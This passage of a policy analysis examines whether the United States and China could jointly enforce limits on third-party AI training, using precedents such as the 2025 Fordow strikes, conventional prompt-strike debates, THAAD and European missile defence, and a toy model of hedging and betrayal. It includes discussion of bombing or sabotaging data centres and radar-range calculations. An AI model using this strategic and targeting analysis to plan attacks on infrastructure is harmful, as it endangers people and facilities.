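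Iran had the advantage of being just across the Gulf, and the commercial cloud sites it hit were not built to withstand a war. The strikes caused little disruption outside the region, and most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups. An AI developer with a copy of its model abroad could do the same if it found enough chips there, which would be difficult for a third party under joint export controls.

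Owners of data centres can also adapt. Iran's Revolutionary Guards followed the attack with a target list of dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies (Balents 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*). By September the UAE was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). A third party that expected an attack might build underground from the start.

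### Iran's buried nuclear plant

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant under a mountain, probably 80 to 90 metres down. On 22 June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri and dropped twelve bombs on Fordow and two on a second site, Natanz. The bombs weigh about 13.6 tonnes each and are the largest conventional penetrating bombs in the American arsenal. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan. More than 125 aircraft took part, including fighters, refuelling tankers and other B-2s that flew west over the Pacific as decoys. Israel had already spent nine days destroying Iranian air defences, and American commanders knew of no shots fired at the bombers on their way in.

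The attackers also knew the site well. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an officer at a Pentagon agency had studied Fordow for more than fifteen years. The bombers aimed at two ventilation shafts. According to Caine, the first bomb on each shaft removed a concrete cap, and most of the others went down the shaft.

Enforcers might know much less about a hidden AI project than about the partner's declared bunkers, because the project might be only months old and inspectors would have visited the bunkers.

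American officials disagreed about the results. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, while an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by only months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July, and the inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Enforcers who bombed a data centre might likewise lose track of the chips that survived.

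### Which forces could reach the partner

Most forces that could destroy a weakly defended data centre would be much less effective against the United States or China. Distance protects the United States in particular.

| Force | Against a weak third party | American use against China | Chinese use against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack drones | Can wreck an undefended building within range | Could reach coastal areas from allied territory or ships, but air defences would stop many | Would have to start from ships or from inside the country |
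| Cruise missiles from ships and submarines | Can hit sites up to about 1,600 km from the launch point | Could reach much of eastern China if the vessels survived near the coast | Could reach coastal areas if the vessels crossed the Pacific undetected |
| Stealth bombers with penetrating bombs | Can damage buried sites | Might reach inland bunkers, but would face far stronger defences than Iran's | China is still developing a stealth bomber |
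| Long-range conventional missiles | Can hit a distant site in well under an hour | Could hit defended sites with little warning | The Pentagon suspects that China is exploring missiles with enough range |

The United States already has most of these forces, along with bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam. Joint enforcement would therefore add little to the threat China faces unless Washington bought many more weapons for it. The threat to the United States might grow more, because China has few military facilities abroad and a duty to help police third parties would give it a reason to acquire tankers, long-range bombers and foreign airfields. If a hidden project were found in Latin America, China might ask to operate military aircraft closer to the United States than it ever has.

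A partner could also recover from an attack better than a third party could. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves its chip supply intact. Over the next year the country would receive as much new computing power as it had before the attack, so it would return to its old level in about eleven months. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to bomb the chip factories too, or attack repeatedly. China still depends partly on foreign chips, so it would recover more slowly if Washington also stopped chip sales.

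### When a conventional attack threatens nuclear forces

Nuclear powers want to be sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to let them strike back. Accurate conventional weapons can threaten that ability. China keeps some of its missiles in tunnels, so American bombs designed to hit buried data centres would also be useful against those tunnels.

An attacker might also damage nuclear forces by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Western analysts suspect that nuclear and conventional units share some command networks. A strike on a headquarters that controlled conventional missiles could cut Beijing's link to nuclear ones. AI data centres could make this problem worse, because commercial and military work may run in the same building. If American missiles destroyed a data centre that helped process Chinese early-warning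 data, Beijing might mistake this for the start of a nuclear war, even if the Americans had been trying to stop a training run.

The defender might also mistake an incoming conventional attack for a nuclear one. The B-2 can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and radar cannot show which are on board. A partner could announce that its bombers were going to attack a third party, but it could also use such an announcement as cover for a surprise attack on the other partner.

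### Missiles for terrorists and small states

The United States debated this danger at length in the 2000s. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon wanted a conventional weapon that could hit any target in the world within about an hour. Officials had in mind a meeting of terrorist leaders, or a missile that a small hostile state was preparing to launch. In 1998 the United States had fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and failed to kill Osama bin Laden, and supporters thought a faster weapon might have succeeded.

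In 2006 the Pentagon proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the nuclear-armed Trident missiles carried by American submarines. Russian early-warning crews could not have told a conventional Trident from a nuclear one. Vladimir Putin warned that year that such a launch could provoke a nuclear counterattack. Supporters replied that the United States could notify Moscow and that nobody would start a nuclear war with one or two missiles. Congress was not persuaded and refused to pay for the conversion.

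The Pentagon turned to gliders, which steer through the upper atmosphere after a rocket carries them to high speed. Their low, flat path looks unlike that of a nuclear ballistic missile, but they can change direction, so a country that detects one has trouble predicting where it will land. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has called this "destination ambiguity". During joint enforcement, Chinese officers who saw an American glider heading for a third party in Central Asia would have only minutes to decide whether its target was in China.

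Russian and Chinese officials never accepted that terrorists and small states were the only intended targets. Russia insisted that the 2010 New START treaty count conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles along with nuclear ones. In 2013 a Chinese military textbook predicted that the United States would use its new missiles against China's nuclear forces and put China at a serious disadvantage. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia and had promised never to use them first. Chinese strategists had to consider whether that promise would still hold after a conventional attack on their nuclear missiles.

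The objections were partly self-serving, since both countries were developing gliders of their own, but it was true that the targets could change. By the late 2010s the Pentagon was justifying the programme mainly by competition with China and Russia, and it had dropped "global" from the name. The Army and Navy versions have a range of about 2,800 km, which suits a war in the western Pacific. American officials may not have hidden this purpose from the start, since they could find a new use for the technology once it existed. A partner in joint enforcement would have to expect that any long-range weapon built to stop third parties could later be aimed at it.

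### Talk of striking China itself

Some American strategists now openly discuss attacks on a great power's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that this sabotage could include physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure as well as cyberattacks.

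In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on what would happen if the United States or China approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The report recommends that the US government run an exercise on the circumstances in which it might act against a Chinese AGI project and the means it might use. The executive summary, which includes this recommendation, does not mention bombing. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first.

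A press article by Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, attributes to the report the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." It also quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility that cyberattacks would not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline makes the proposal sound more like a call for war than the recommendation does. An exercise might just as well convince officials that an attack would fail. RAND, another think tank, has been running exercises on AGI crises since at least 2025 (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

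Chinese officials could notice that a former White House official wants the US government to study how to stop China's AI projects. If Washington then proposed a joint strike force for use against third parties, they would probably ask whether its plans and training could also be used against China.

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes threats that enforce well-defined safety standards from pre-emptive strikes, which become more likely partly because no such standards exist. Clear rules could reassure a partner that nobody will attack while it complies, but they would be less reassuring in a dispute over whether it had complied.

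### What nuclear weapons still protect

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power dominate another. His argument is about the military effects of AGI, but it also applies to added strike forces. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, whereas before nuclear weapons a country had to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

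Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the issue. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may therefore prevail, even if its conventional forces are weaker.

To escape this situation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of those that survived. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and an attack on each has an independent 95 per cent chance of success. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of success against each, at least one launcher would survive about 63 per cent of the time. Submarines and decoys would make the task harder, and nobody could test the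 whole plan beforehand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a secure ability to retaliate would limit what even a large AI lead could achieve.

China's nuclear arsenal is a good reason to doubt that a few extra bombers would let Washington dictate to Beijing. But an arsenal that can protect a country from conquest does not necessarily protect its data centres. Washington would hardly believe a Chinese threat to destroy American cities over one damaged building. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones it had smuggled into the country, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack.

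The auction could also turn out differently if leaders believed that AI would decide their country's future. They might then accept a much higher risk of war to destroy a rival's training site or defend their own. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that such beliefs can affect stability whether or not they are true.

Fearon accepts that a country whose nuclear forces look less secure will try to restore its ability to retaliate, and that this can be dangerous in itself. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. If the partners bought more weapons that could reach buried or distant sites, Beijing might expand its arsenal further or prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. Beijing would then have only minutes to work out whether American missiles were heading for a third party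 or for China.

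## Missile defence against Iran and North Korea as a precedent

For most of this century, the United States justified its missile defences as protection against Iran and North Korea, while Russia and China treated the same interceptors and radars as a threat to themselves. Diplomats had years to find ways to reassure Russia and China, and they tried several that partners in joint enforcement would probably try too.

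The objections are reasonable because a country with good enough interceptors could strike first and then shoot down the few nuclear missiles its enemy had left, even though an interceptor cannot itself destroy a city. In Jervis's terms, missile defence is a defensive weapon that a rival can reasonably mistake for part of an offensive one.

### Interceptors in Europe

In 2007 the Bush administration planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles that Iran might one day build. Russia then had 530 land-based intercontinental missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reaffirms Europe Anti-Missile Plan*, so ten interceptors could hardly have weakened a Russian attack. In a speech in Munich that February, Vladimir Putin conceded that the American system did not yet work well, but said nobody knew whether it eventually would.

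Barack Obama replaced the plan on 17 September 2009 with the European Phased Adaptive Approach. It used a smaller interceptor, the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), on warships and at two land bases. The Pentagon would introduce faster versions as Iran's missiles improved.

| Phase | Interceptor | Top speed | Main location | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SM-3 IA | About 3.3 km/s | Ships in the Mediterranean | 2011 |
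| 2 | SM-3 IB | About 3.3 km/s | Romania | 2015 |
| 3 | SM-3 IIA | About 4.5 km/s | Poland | 2018 |
| 4 | SM-3 IIB | About 5.5 km/s | Poland | Early 2020s |

Russia welcomed the change cautiously, then objected to the later phases. An intercontinental missile travels at roughly 7 km/s, so an interceptor cannot catch it from behind and has to reach a point on its path before the missile does. A faster interceptor can reach more of those points in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011) counted roughly 440 interceptors planned for 43 ships and the two land bases, and concluded that the faster versions could in theory hit Russian missiles.

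Jaganath Sankaran's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* tested that possibility with a computer model. In the model, the fastest interceptor, fired from Poland at the moment of a Russian launch, could reach missiles from five sites in western Russia but not from at least nine others. With a delay of more than 45 seconds, it could reach none. Sankaran thought a realistic delay was at least 155 seconds, because the best-placed radar, in northern Norway, would need about 140 seconds to detect the missile and the system would need another 15 to calculate where to aim. Some retired Russian generals reached similar conclusions about the bases in Poland and Romania.

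On 15 March 2013 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the fourth phase. He also announced that the number of interceptors defending the United States itself would rise from 30 to 44 (Mostly Missile Defense, *U.S. Announces EPAA Phase IV cancellation*, 2013). The Pentagon said the decision had nothing to do with Russia. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, agreed that it was no concession and said Russia's objections stood.

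Removing the interceptor that Russia complained about most did not settle the dispute. Most of the remaining interceptors would be on ships, which the US Navy could move to the Barents Sea. The 155-second delay also depended on American sensors. Sankaran calculated that if a planned set of tracking satellites had shortened the delay, ships in northern waters carrying the fastest interceptors could have hit Russian missiles. The Pentagon had also cancelled those satellites, but a later government could build better ones. Under joint enforcement, a partner could similarly make an existing missile more dangerous by improving the satellites or chip records that guide it.

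### A radar in South Korea

The United States and South Korea announced in July 2016 that they would deploy a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery to defend against North Korean missiles. American forces installed it at Seongju, in the south-east of the country, in 2017. A standard battery has 48 interceptors, but China objected mainly to the radar.

The radar can work in two modes. In terminal mode it guides the battery's own interceptors, and South Korean press reports gave its range as about 600 km, enough to cover North Korea. In forward-based mode it tracks missiles soon after launch and passes the data to other American defences, with a reported range of 1,800 to 2,000 km. The physicist George Lewis, in Mostly Missile Defense's *THAAD Radar Ranges* (2016), found published figures up to 3,000 km and showed that most of them could be right. Range depends on how strongly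 the target reflects radar waves, how long the radar looks at it and how clear a signal the operators need. Taking an 870 km estimate by Lewis and Theodore Postol as the baseline, the range R in kilometres is

R = 870 × [(σ ÷ 0.01) × (t ÷ 0.1) × (20 ÷ S)]^¼

σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much it reflects, in square metres. t is the number of seconds the radar spends on each look, and S is the required ratio of signal to noise. If the radar looks for one second instead of a tenth, the range rises to about 1,550 km, but it can then follow only a tenth as many targets. If it is also watching a rocket's upper stage, which might reflect ten times as much as a warhead, the range reaches about 2,750 km.

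American officials said the radar would stay in terminal mode. But the hardware is the same in both modes, and crews can switch between them in eight hours or less by changing the software and communications equipment. Lewis thought that China could tell which mode the radar was in, but that nothing technical or legal prevented a quick switch. China would thus probably notice a switch, but it would have only hours to respond.

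Two Chinese specialists argued that the radar weakens China's deterrent. Li (2016), in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK*, argued that designers shape the nose and sides of a warhead to reflect very little radar energy but cannot do this as effectively for the back. A radar in South Korea would see the backs of warheads heading for the United States, and of those China tested by firing them westward from its north-east. The data might help the United States tell real warheads from decoys, which is the hardest part of missile defence. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University argued in RSIS's *South Korea's THAAD* (2016) that earlier tracking would let American defenders fire, see whether they had hit and fire again. Wu called the effect serious but limited, saying it would leave China's deterrent "undermined, not neutralised". The effect mattered because China had few missiles that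 could reach the United States, and fewer still would survive a first strike.

Sankaran and Fearey (2017), in *Missile defense and strategic stability*, disagreed. They calculated that the radar could track a warhead at 800 km at most, and more realistically at 600 km. All but one of the missile paths they plotted from known Chinese bases were out of range of a site near Seoul, and China could avoid detection on that one by firing the missile on a steeper path. Seongju is even farther away. They added that American satellites could already watch any missile while its engines burned. The United States also had two radars of the same type in Japan, which further limits how much another radar would expose.

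Much of the disagreement comes from the numbers each side puts into the formula. Sankaran and Fearey's 800 km figure assumes a cross-section of 0.01 square metres and a radar look lasting a tenth of a second. Li gives no cross-section for the back of a warhead, but a value ten times as large would raise the range to about 1,400 km. Telling warheads from decoys takes a clearer signal, and if the required signal-to-noise ratio were 100 instead of 20, the range would fall back to about 950 km. Outsiders cannot settle this because the actual values are secret, and the American and Chinese governments would each have to reveal something sensitive to prove their case.

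Better data might not have ended the dispute. When the United States offered a technical briefing in early 2016, a Chinese spokesman replied that China did not consider the matter simply technical. Sankaran and Fearey suspected that Beijing's real worry was the growth of American alliances around China. According to the Institute for China-America Studies' *THAAD Deployment in South Korea*, Chinese analysts could not see how THAAD would help against North Korea and inferred that China was the target. Americans who could not understand the Chinese objections assumed that China wanted to weaken the alliance.

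Li and Wu both proposed using Green Pine, an Israeli radar with a range of about 500 km that South Korea already owned. A physical limit on what the radar could detect would then have replaced a promise about how the Americans would use it. However, Lewis guessed that Green Pine could not yet work with THAAD interceptors and saw little reason for anyone to pay for the changes. A weaker radar would probably also have been worse at distinguishing North Korean warheads from decoys.

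China punished South Korea instead of the United States. In 2017 it stopped group tours to the country, and the number of Chinese visitors roughly halved. The Korean company Lotte had given up a golf course for the THAAD site, and Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China, citing fire safety violations. South Korean pop groups lost concerts and television appearances. Beijing never formally admitted to sanctions, which made it harder for Seoul to challenge them.

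On 31 October 2017 China and South Korea announced that they would repair relations, and the existing THAAD battery stayed in place. South Korea's foreign minister had just told parliament that Seoul was not considering more batteries, would not join an American regional missile defence network and would not form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. Beijing treated these "three noes" as a commitment, but the government that took office in Seoul in 2022 said they only stated the previous government's position. China then claimed that South Korea had also promised to restrict use of the existing battery, which Seoul denied.

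A country that hosted equipment for joint enforcement might face similar pressure. If Japan or Singapore let American enforcers install antennas or base aircraft there, China could punish the host more easily than it could punish the United States.

### Sharing data with Russia

American and Russian officials also tried to combine parts of their early-warning systems. RAMOS, the Russian-American Observation Satellites, began in 1992 as a plan to photograph clouds, sunlight glinting off water and rocket launches from two angles at once. The pictures would have helped both countries design warning satellites that could detect fainter missiles and raise fewer false alarms. A.T. Stair, the American chief scientist, wanted each country to build and fly its own satellite to the same specification and share only the data. Stair (2023) recalls in *Memories of Project RAMOS* that Pentagon security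 officials approved the idea in a telephone call of two or three hours.

The Russian security service was harder to satisfy. The Americans had approached two military space organisations, one of which built spy satellites. At a meeting with both, security officers told the Americans they were under arrest. According to Stair, the officers backed down after some hours, but the spy satellite builder had to leave the project.

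In July 2000 the Pentagon redesigned RAMOS. Russia would build both satellites, each would carry instruments from both countries, and a joint centre in Moscow would control them. Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS*, written by a member of the American science team, explains that under the new design, US arms export rules restricted what the Americans could tell their Russian colleagues and what equipment they could put on Russian satellites. These rules had mattered much less when each side was responsible for its own satellite.

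The two governments also argued about taxes, customs duties and liability (Pikayev, *U.S.–Russian Missile Defense Cooperation*, 2003). Congress cut the funding, and talks on a formal agreement went slowly (Aviation Week, *RAMOS satellite launch delayed, DOD says*). *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Missile Defense* (2003) suggests that Russian leaders thought RAMOS too small to be worth much attention. The United States cancelled RAMOS in 2004 after spending $120 million, without launching either satellite.

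A second project seemed simpler. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit together and compare warnings of missile launches. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gave an American and a Russian head equal authority over the centre. Each country would report the time and place of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction and, for ballistic missiles, where and when the payload would land. It would send processed results without identifying the satellite or radar that had produced them, which protected sources far better than the unfiltered sharing in Article X of the draft AI agreement. The officers would start with the two countries' own launches and later add certain launches by third countries.

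The negotiators had postponed the questions of tax and liability, and the agreement did not allow construction to begin until the two sides had settled liability, which they never did. Fox News quoted a Pentagon official as saying that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. The official still hoped to open the centre for testing by the end of 2002. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the centre was never built because of "liability and tax issues".

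The two governments could probably have solved the tax problem if they had badly wanted to, but neither probably valued the centre enough to overrule its own officials. Joint enforcement would raise many more questions of this kind, including who pays when inspectors damage a data centre. Governments that really feared superintelligence might settle them quickly, but the technical body would be in trouble if it had to wait for agreement on import duties.

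### Sharing control of the shield

In June 2007 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States jointly monitor Iranian missile launches from a Soviet-era radar that Russia leased and operated at Gabala, in Azerbaijan. A month later he added a new radar in southern Russia to the offer and proposed a wider European system with Russia as an equal partner. In return, Washington would have to freeze its plans for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic.

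The Americans wanted the Gabala data but would not accept the condition. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, called Gabala "an additional capability". It could detect a launch, while the radar planned for the Czech Republic could track a warhead precisely enough to guide an interceptor. The two governments also disagreed about how soon Iran could have long-range missiles. The United States thought it could happen before 2015. Russian officials thought it was at least 15 to 20 years away, and wanted a joint assessment before anybody deployed anything. They apparently expected the Gabala data to prove them right.

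*Illusive Visions and Practical Realities* (Weitz, 2010) describes two further American worries, which officials were less willing to discuss in public. Under dual-key control, a tool works only if both partners authorise it, so Moscow might block the tracking or interception of an Iranian missile. Russian officers would also learn how American defences worked, and that knowledge might reach Iran or North Korea. Russia gave up the Gabala radar station in 2012 after failing to agree on the rent with Azerbaijan.

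NATO and Russia tried again after a summit in Lisbon in November 2010. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, proposed dividing the defence of Europe into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its sector towards NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. The two sides would have equal authority over decisions to launch interceptors. NATO wanted two separate systems that exchanged data, and argued that it could not hand the defence of its members to an outsider. By July 2011 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had accepted that they would not agree on sectors, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia admits no chance of sectoral missile defense with NATO* (2011). NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

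Russia wanted control because a partner that only receives data cannot stop the other side from using its interceptors. The United States and its allies refused because a few minutes' delay could let a missile through. An AI training run lasts for days or months, so joint enforcers would usually have more time to consult. They would have much less time if they wanted to shut down a large cluster within hours of finding it.

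Joint committees of American and Russian experts later considered a more modest idea, which was to build a new radar together. According to the National Academies, it could help both countries defend against Iran without helping either one stop the other's retaliation. As with the listening posts in Xinjiang, the partners would rely on the equipment's location, not on promises about its use.

### Inspections and guarantees

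In 2007 and 2008, American officials also offered Russia ways to check US plans. They suggested letting Russian personnel inspect the Polish and Czech sites, keeping the sites switched off until Iran had tested a missile able to threaten Europe, and negotiating limits on the number of interceptors.

Weitz describes how these offers failed. Russia wanted officers permanently at the sites, to watch them "second-by-second". Polish and Czech leaders were annoyed that Washington had not consulted them first, and refused to host Russian soldiers again. They would consider temporary visits if their own inspectors could visit Russian sites, but Russia refused. The Americans never said what limits on future deployments they would accept, how long the limits would last or whether other regions would be covered. Washington wanted to be free to build more interceptors if Iran built more missiles.

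After the switch to the SM-3, Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that the system would not target its nuclear forces. Russian experts explained in 2012 that this would mean changing the radars' software, keeping American warships away from the paths of Russian missiles, stationing Russian observers at NATO sites and agreeing on how to monitor these measures. Ellen Tauscher, the American envoy on missile defence, replied that the United States would accept no limits on the system's capabilities or numbers, or on where its ships went. The ships had other jobs besides missile defence. The Senate had also said it opposed any limits when it approved the New START nuclear treaty. Tauscher offered a non-binding political statement instead.

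Even a treaty might not have reassured Moscow for long. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and lawfully withdrew from it in 2002. The European Leadership Network's *Obama's missile defence flexibility* suggested a political promise might be enough if it came with technical verification. The State Department had already invited Russia to observe flight tests so that its experts could confirm the interceptors' speed. But Sankaran points out that Russia could estimate the speed with its own satellites. Russia could learn little from the tests about interceptors that the United States had not yet built.

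Later events partly justified Russia's concern about upgrades. In November 2020 an American destroyer near Hawaii used an SM-3 IIA, the interceptor intended for Poland, to shoot down a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The test showed that the interceptor could hit a kind of missile the European system was not meant to stop. It does not refute Sankaran's calculations, because it simulated an attack on Hawaii and the geometry is different for Russian missiles passing Poland. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered plans for a much larger shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Until then, American policy had been to rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China.

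Russia's motives were also mixed. American officials came to believe that Russian leaders knew the system was no threat to their large arsenal, and were using the dispute to justify military spending or to claim a say over Poland and the Czech Republic. A partner in joint enforcement could likewise exaggerate its fears to gain bargaining power. If China did this, American negotiators would have trouble knowing which concessions would reassure it and which would only lead to further demands.

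### How far the comparison goes

Russia and China supported UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but that did not commit them to any view of how soon Iranian missiles could reach Europe. Nor did anyone ask them to help enforce a ban they had agreed to. Under the draft AI agreement, both sponsors would have accepted the same training ceiling and the same presumption about anyone who broke it. They would argue less about whether a threat existed and more about whether a particular project had exceeded the ceiling. Each would also have its own enforcement tools, whereas Russia and China mostly watched the United States build missile defences.

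Joint enforcement is also harder because a partner could use a shut-off command or a bomber without waiting for the other to act, whereas an interceptor is used only after somebody launches a missile. But missile defence threatened Russia's and China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which they thought their survival depended on. A government might worry less about its data centres, unless it expected its future to depend on AI.

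China would also have more bargaining power than Russia had. The United States could defend itself against Iran without Russia's help, so it could turn down the Gabala data. But it could not verify a halt in China without Chinese cooperation, so Beijing could refuse to open its chip records until Washington accepted the kind of binding limits it had refused Russia on missile defence.

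## Whether fear of the tools would end the partnership

Russia and China objected to American missile defences for years, but they had no partnership with the United States in that field to leave. In joint enforcement, a partner that feared the tools could leave, and might withdraw its chips, its intelligence and its influence over third parties. The partnership would undermine itself if it created tools whose threat to a member outweighed what that member gained from stopping third parties.

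### When a member should stay

A member should stay as long as

B > q × D

B is the benefit a member gets from stopping third parties' AI projects, beyond what it could achieve alone; q is the chance that its partner will turn the tools on it; and D is the extra harm the tools would let the partner do to it. If B is 10 and D is 100, the member should stay as long as it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 10 per cent.

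The condition has to hold for each partner separately, and the two may disagree most about B. A government would accept almost any exposure to prevent a superintelligence if it expects any superintelligence to kill everyone, but it would have little reason to accept any exposure if it thinks third parties are years behind and not very dangerous.

A partner that misused the tools would also lose its own benefit from the partnership, so q should be low while both sides still want something from each other. A war over Taiwan could quickly change that.

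### How hedging could feed on itself

Each partner would probably take some precautions against betrayal. It might keep spare chips off the register, maintain secret access to the other's networks or buy extra missiles. If the other side noticed, it would take more precautions too. The following model only illustrates this process, and its numbers are invented.

Let h be the amount of hedging each side does:

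h = a + r × (the other side's h)

a is the hedging a government would do whatever its partner did, and r is how strongly it reacts to the partner's hedging. If a is 10 and r is 0.5, each side starts at 10, sees the other's 10 and moves to 15, then to 17.5, and both settle at 20. In general they settle at a ÷ (1 − r). With r at 0.9 they settle at 100. If r is 1 or more, every increase provokes another at least as large, and there is no stable level.

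Hedging makes betrayal more likely, because hidden forces make a surprise attack easier and their discovery can provide an excuse for one. Suppose q = 0.02 + 0.002h and B = 10.

| Reaction (r) | Hedging (h) | Chance of betrayal (q) | Added exposure (D) | Expected cost (q × D) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 6% | 100 | 6 | Stay |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 100 | 22% | 100 | 22 | Leave |
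| 0.9 | 100 | 22% | 40 | 8.8 | Stay |

Nervous partners may therefore be unable to tolerate tools that calm partners would accept. The last row shows that even a nervous partnership could last if the tools were less dangerous and the hedging had a limit.

The problem might take a while to appear. With r at 0.9 and D at 100, the expected loss is 4 in the first round of hedging and does not pass 10 until the fifth. If a round took a year, the partners could work together for four years before either had reason to leave.

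The model leaves out that some hedges reduce the damage a betrayal could do. A country with a secret reserve of chips would lose less if its partner shut down the rest. But a country would also need a secret reserve for a forbidden training run, so a partner that discovered one would have to treat it as a possible violation, even if it was only a precaution.

### Why the partnership might fail

Together, the tools can add more danger than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of knowing where a small data centre is, and a 50 per cent chance of destroying it if the location is known. The attacker's overall chance of success is 15 per cent. A chip register that raised the first figure to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance to 45 per cent. Better weapons that raised the second figure to 90 per cent would raise it to 27 per cent. Both together would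 raise it to 81 per cent, a gain of 66 percentage points, whereas the separate gains add up to only 42. Negotiators who assessed each tool on its own would therefore underestimate D.

China would also be more exposed than the United States, because it depends on American chip designs and has more secrets for inspectors to uncover. Suppose B is 10 for each country and q is 15 per cent, but D is 100 for China and 30 for the United States. The United States then gains 5.5 and China loses 5. Washington could in principle keep China in the partnership by offering it something worth more than 5. The obvious offer is better access to American chips, but that would make China more dependent on them and increase its exposure.

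Success could also weaken the partnership. If joint enforcement stopped every forbidden project for ten years, officials in both capitals would see little danger from third parties and a great deal from each other. They might be underestimating third parties, which could start again as soon as enforcement stopped and would need fewer chips as algorithms improved. But governments act on the danger they see. American and Chinese intelligence services lost their reason to cooperate in Xinjiang when the Soviet Union collapsed, though that threat really had gone.

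Leaving would be dangerous, because a member cannot take back what its partner has learned. In the third row of the table, staying is worth 10 − 22, or −12. If half the added exposure remains after the member leaves and the chance of attack rises to 30 per cent, leaving is worth −15. The member would therefore stay, although it would have been better off never joining. A cautious government might foresee this and refuse to join.

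The draft agreement's one-year notice period could make matters worse. A partner that received notice would still have current information about the other's chips for a year. If it suspected the other was leaving to build superintelligence, it would be under pressure to act before the year ended, and the departing partner would know this.

### Why it might last

Most of the tools would add little to what the United States and China can already do to each other. The biggest additions would be remote shut-off, the locations of smaller sites and what inspectors learned inside. If the partners did without remote shut-off, D might be nearer to 40 than to 100.

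Cooperation could also reduce hedging, because inspectors who regularly visited the partner's data centres would leave their government with less to guess about. If this lowered a from 10 to 3 in the nervous partnership, hedging would settle at 30 and the expected cost would be 8, low enough for both partners to stay. The same visits would raise D, so the net effect depends on whether inspectors learn more about compliance or about targets.

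The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the best historical evidence that deep rivals can police third parties together. Some scholars describe the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two views. Its model implies that the superpowers had to coerce some states, but could do so only because most states complied voluntarily.

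They call this collusion because the superpowers often reached their understandings in private and at other countries' expense. Working together let the superpowers share the burden and protect themselves from each other. If Washington had pressured a friendly government alone, Moscow could have exploited the quarrel.

According to the summaries in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were slow to collude because, until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became more troublesome allies. From then on, they generally pressed other countries to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious activity and refused to help states that wanted nuclear weapons.

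In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed by satellite that there was a test site, and South Africa abandoned it under pressure from both superpowers and several Western European governments. This was close to joint enforcement, even though each superpower had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

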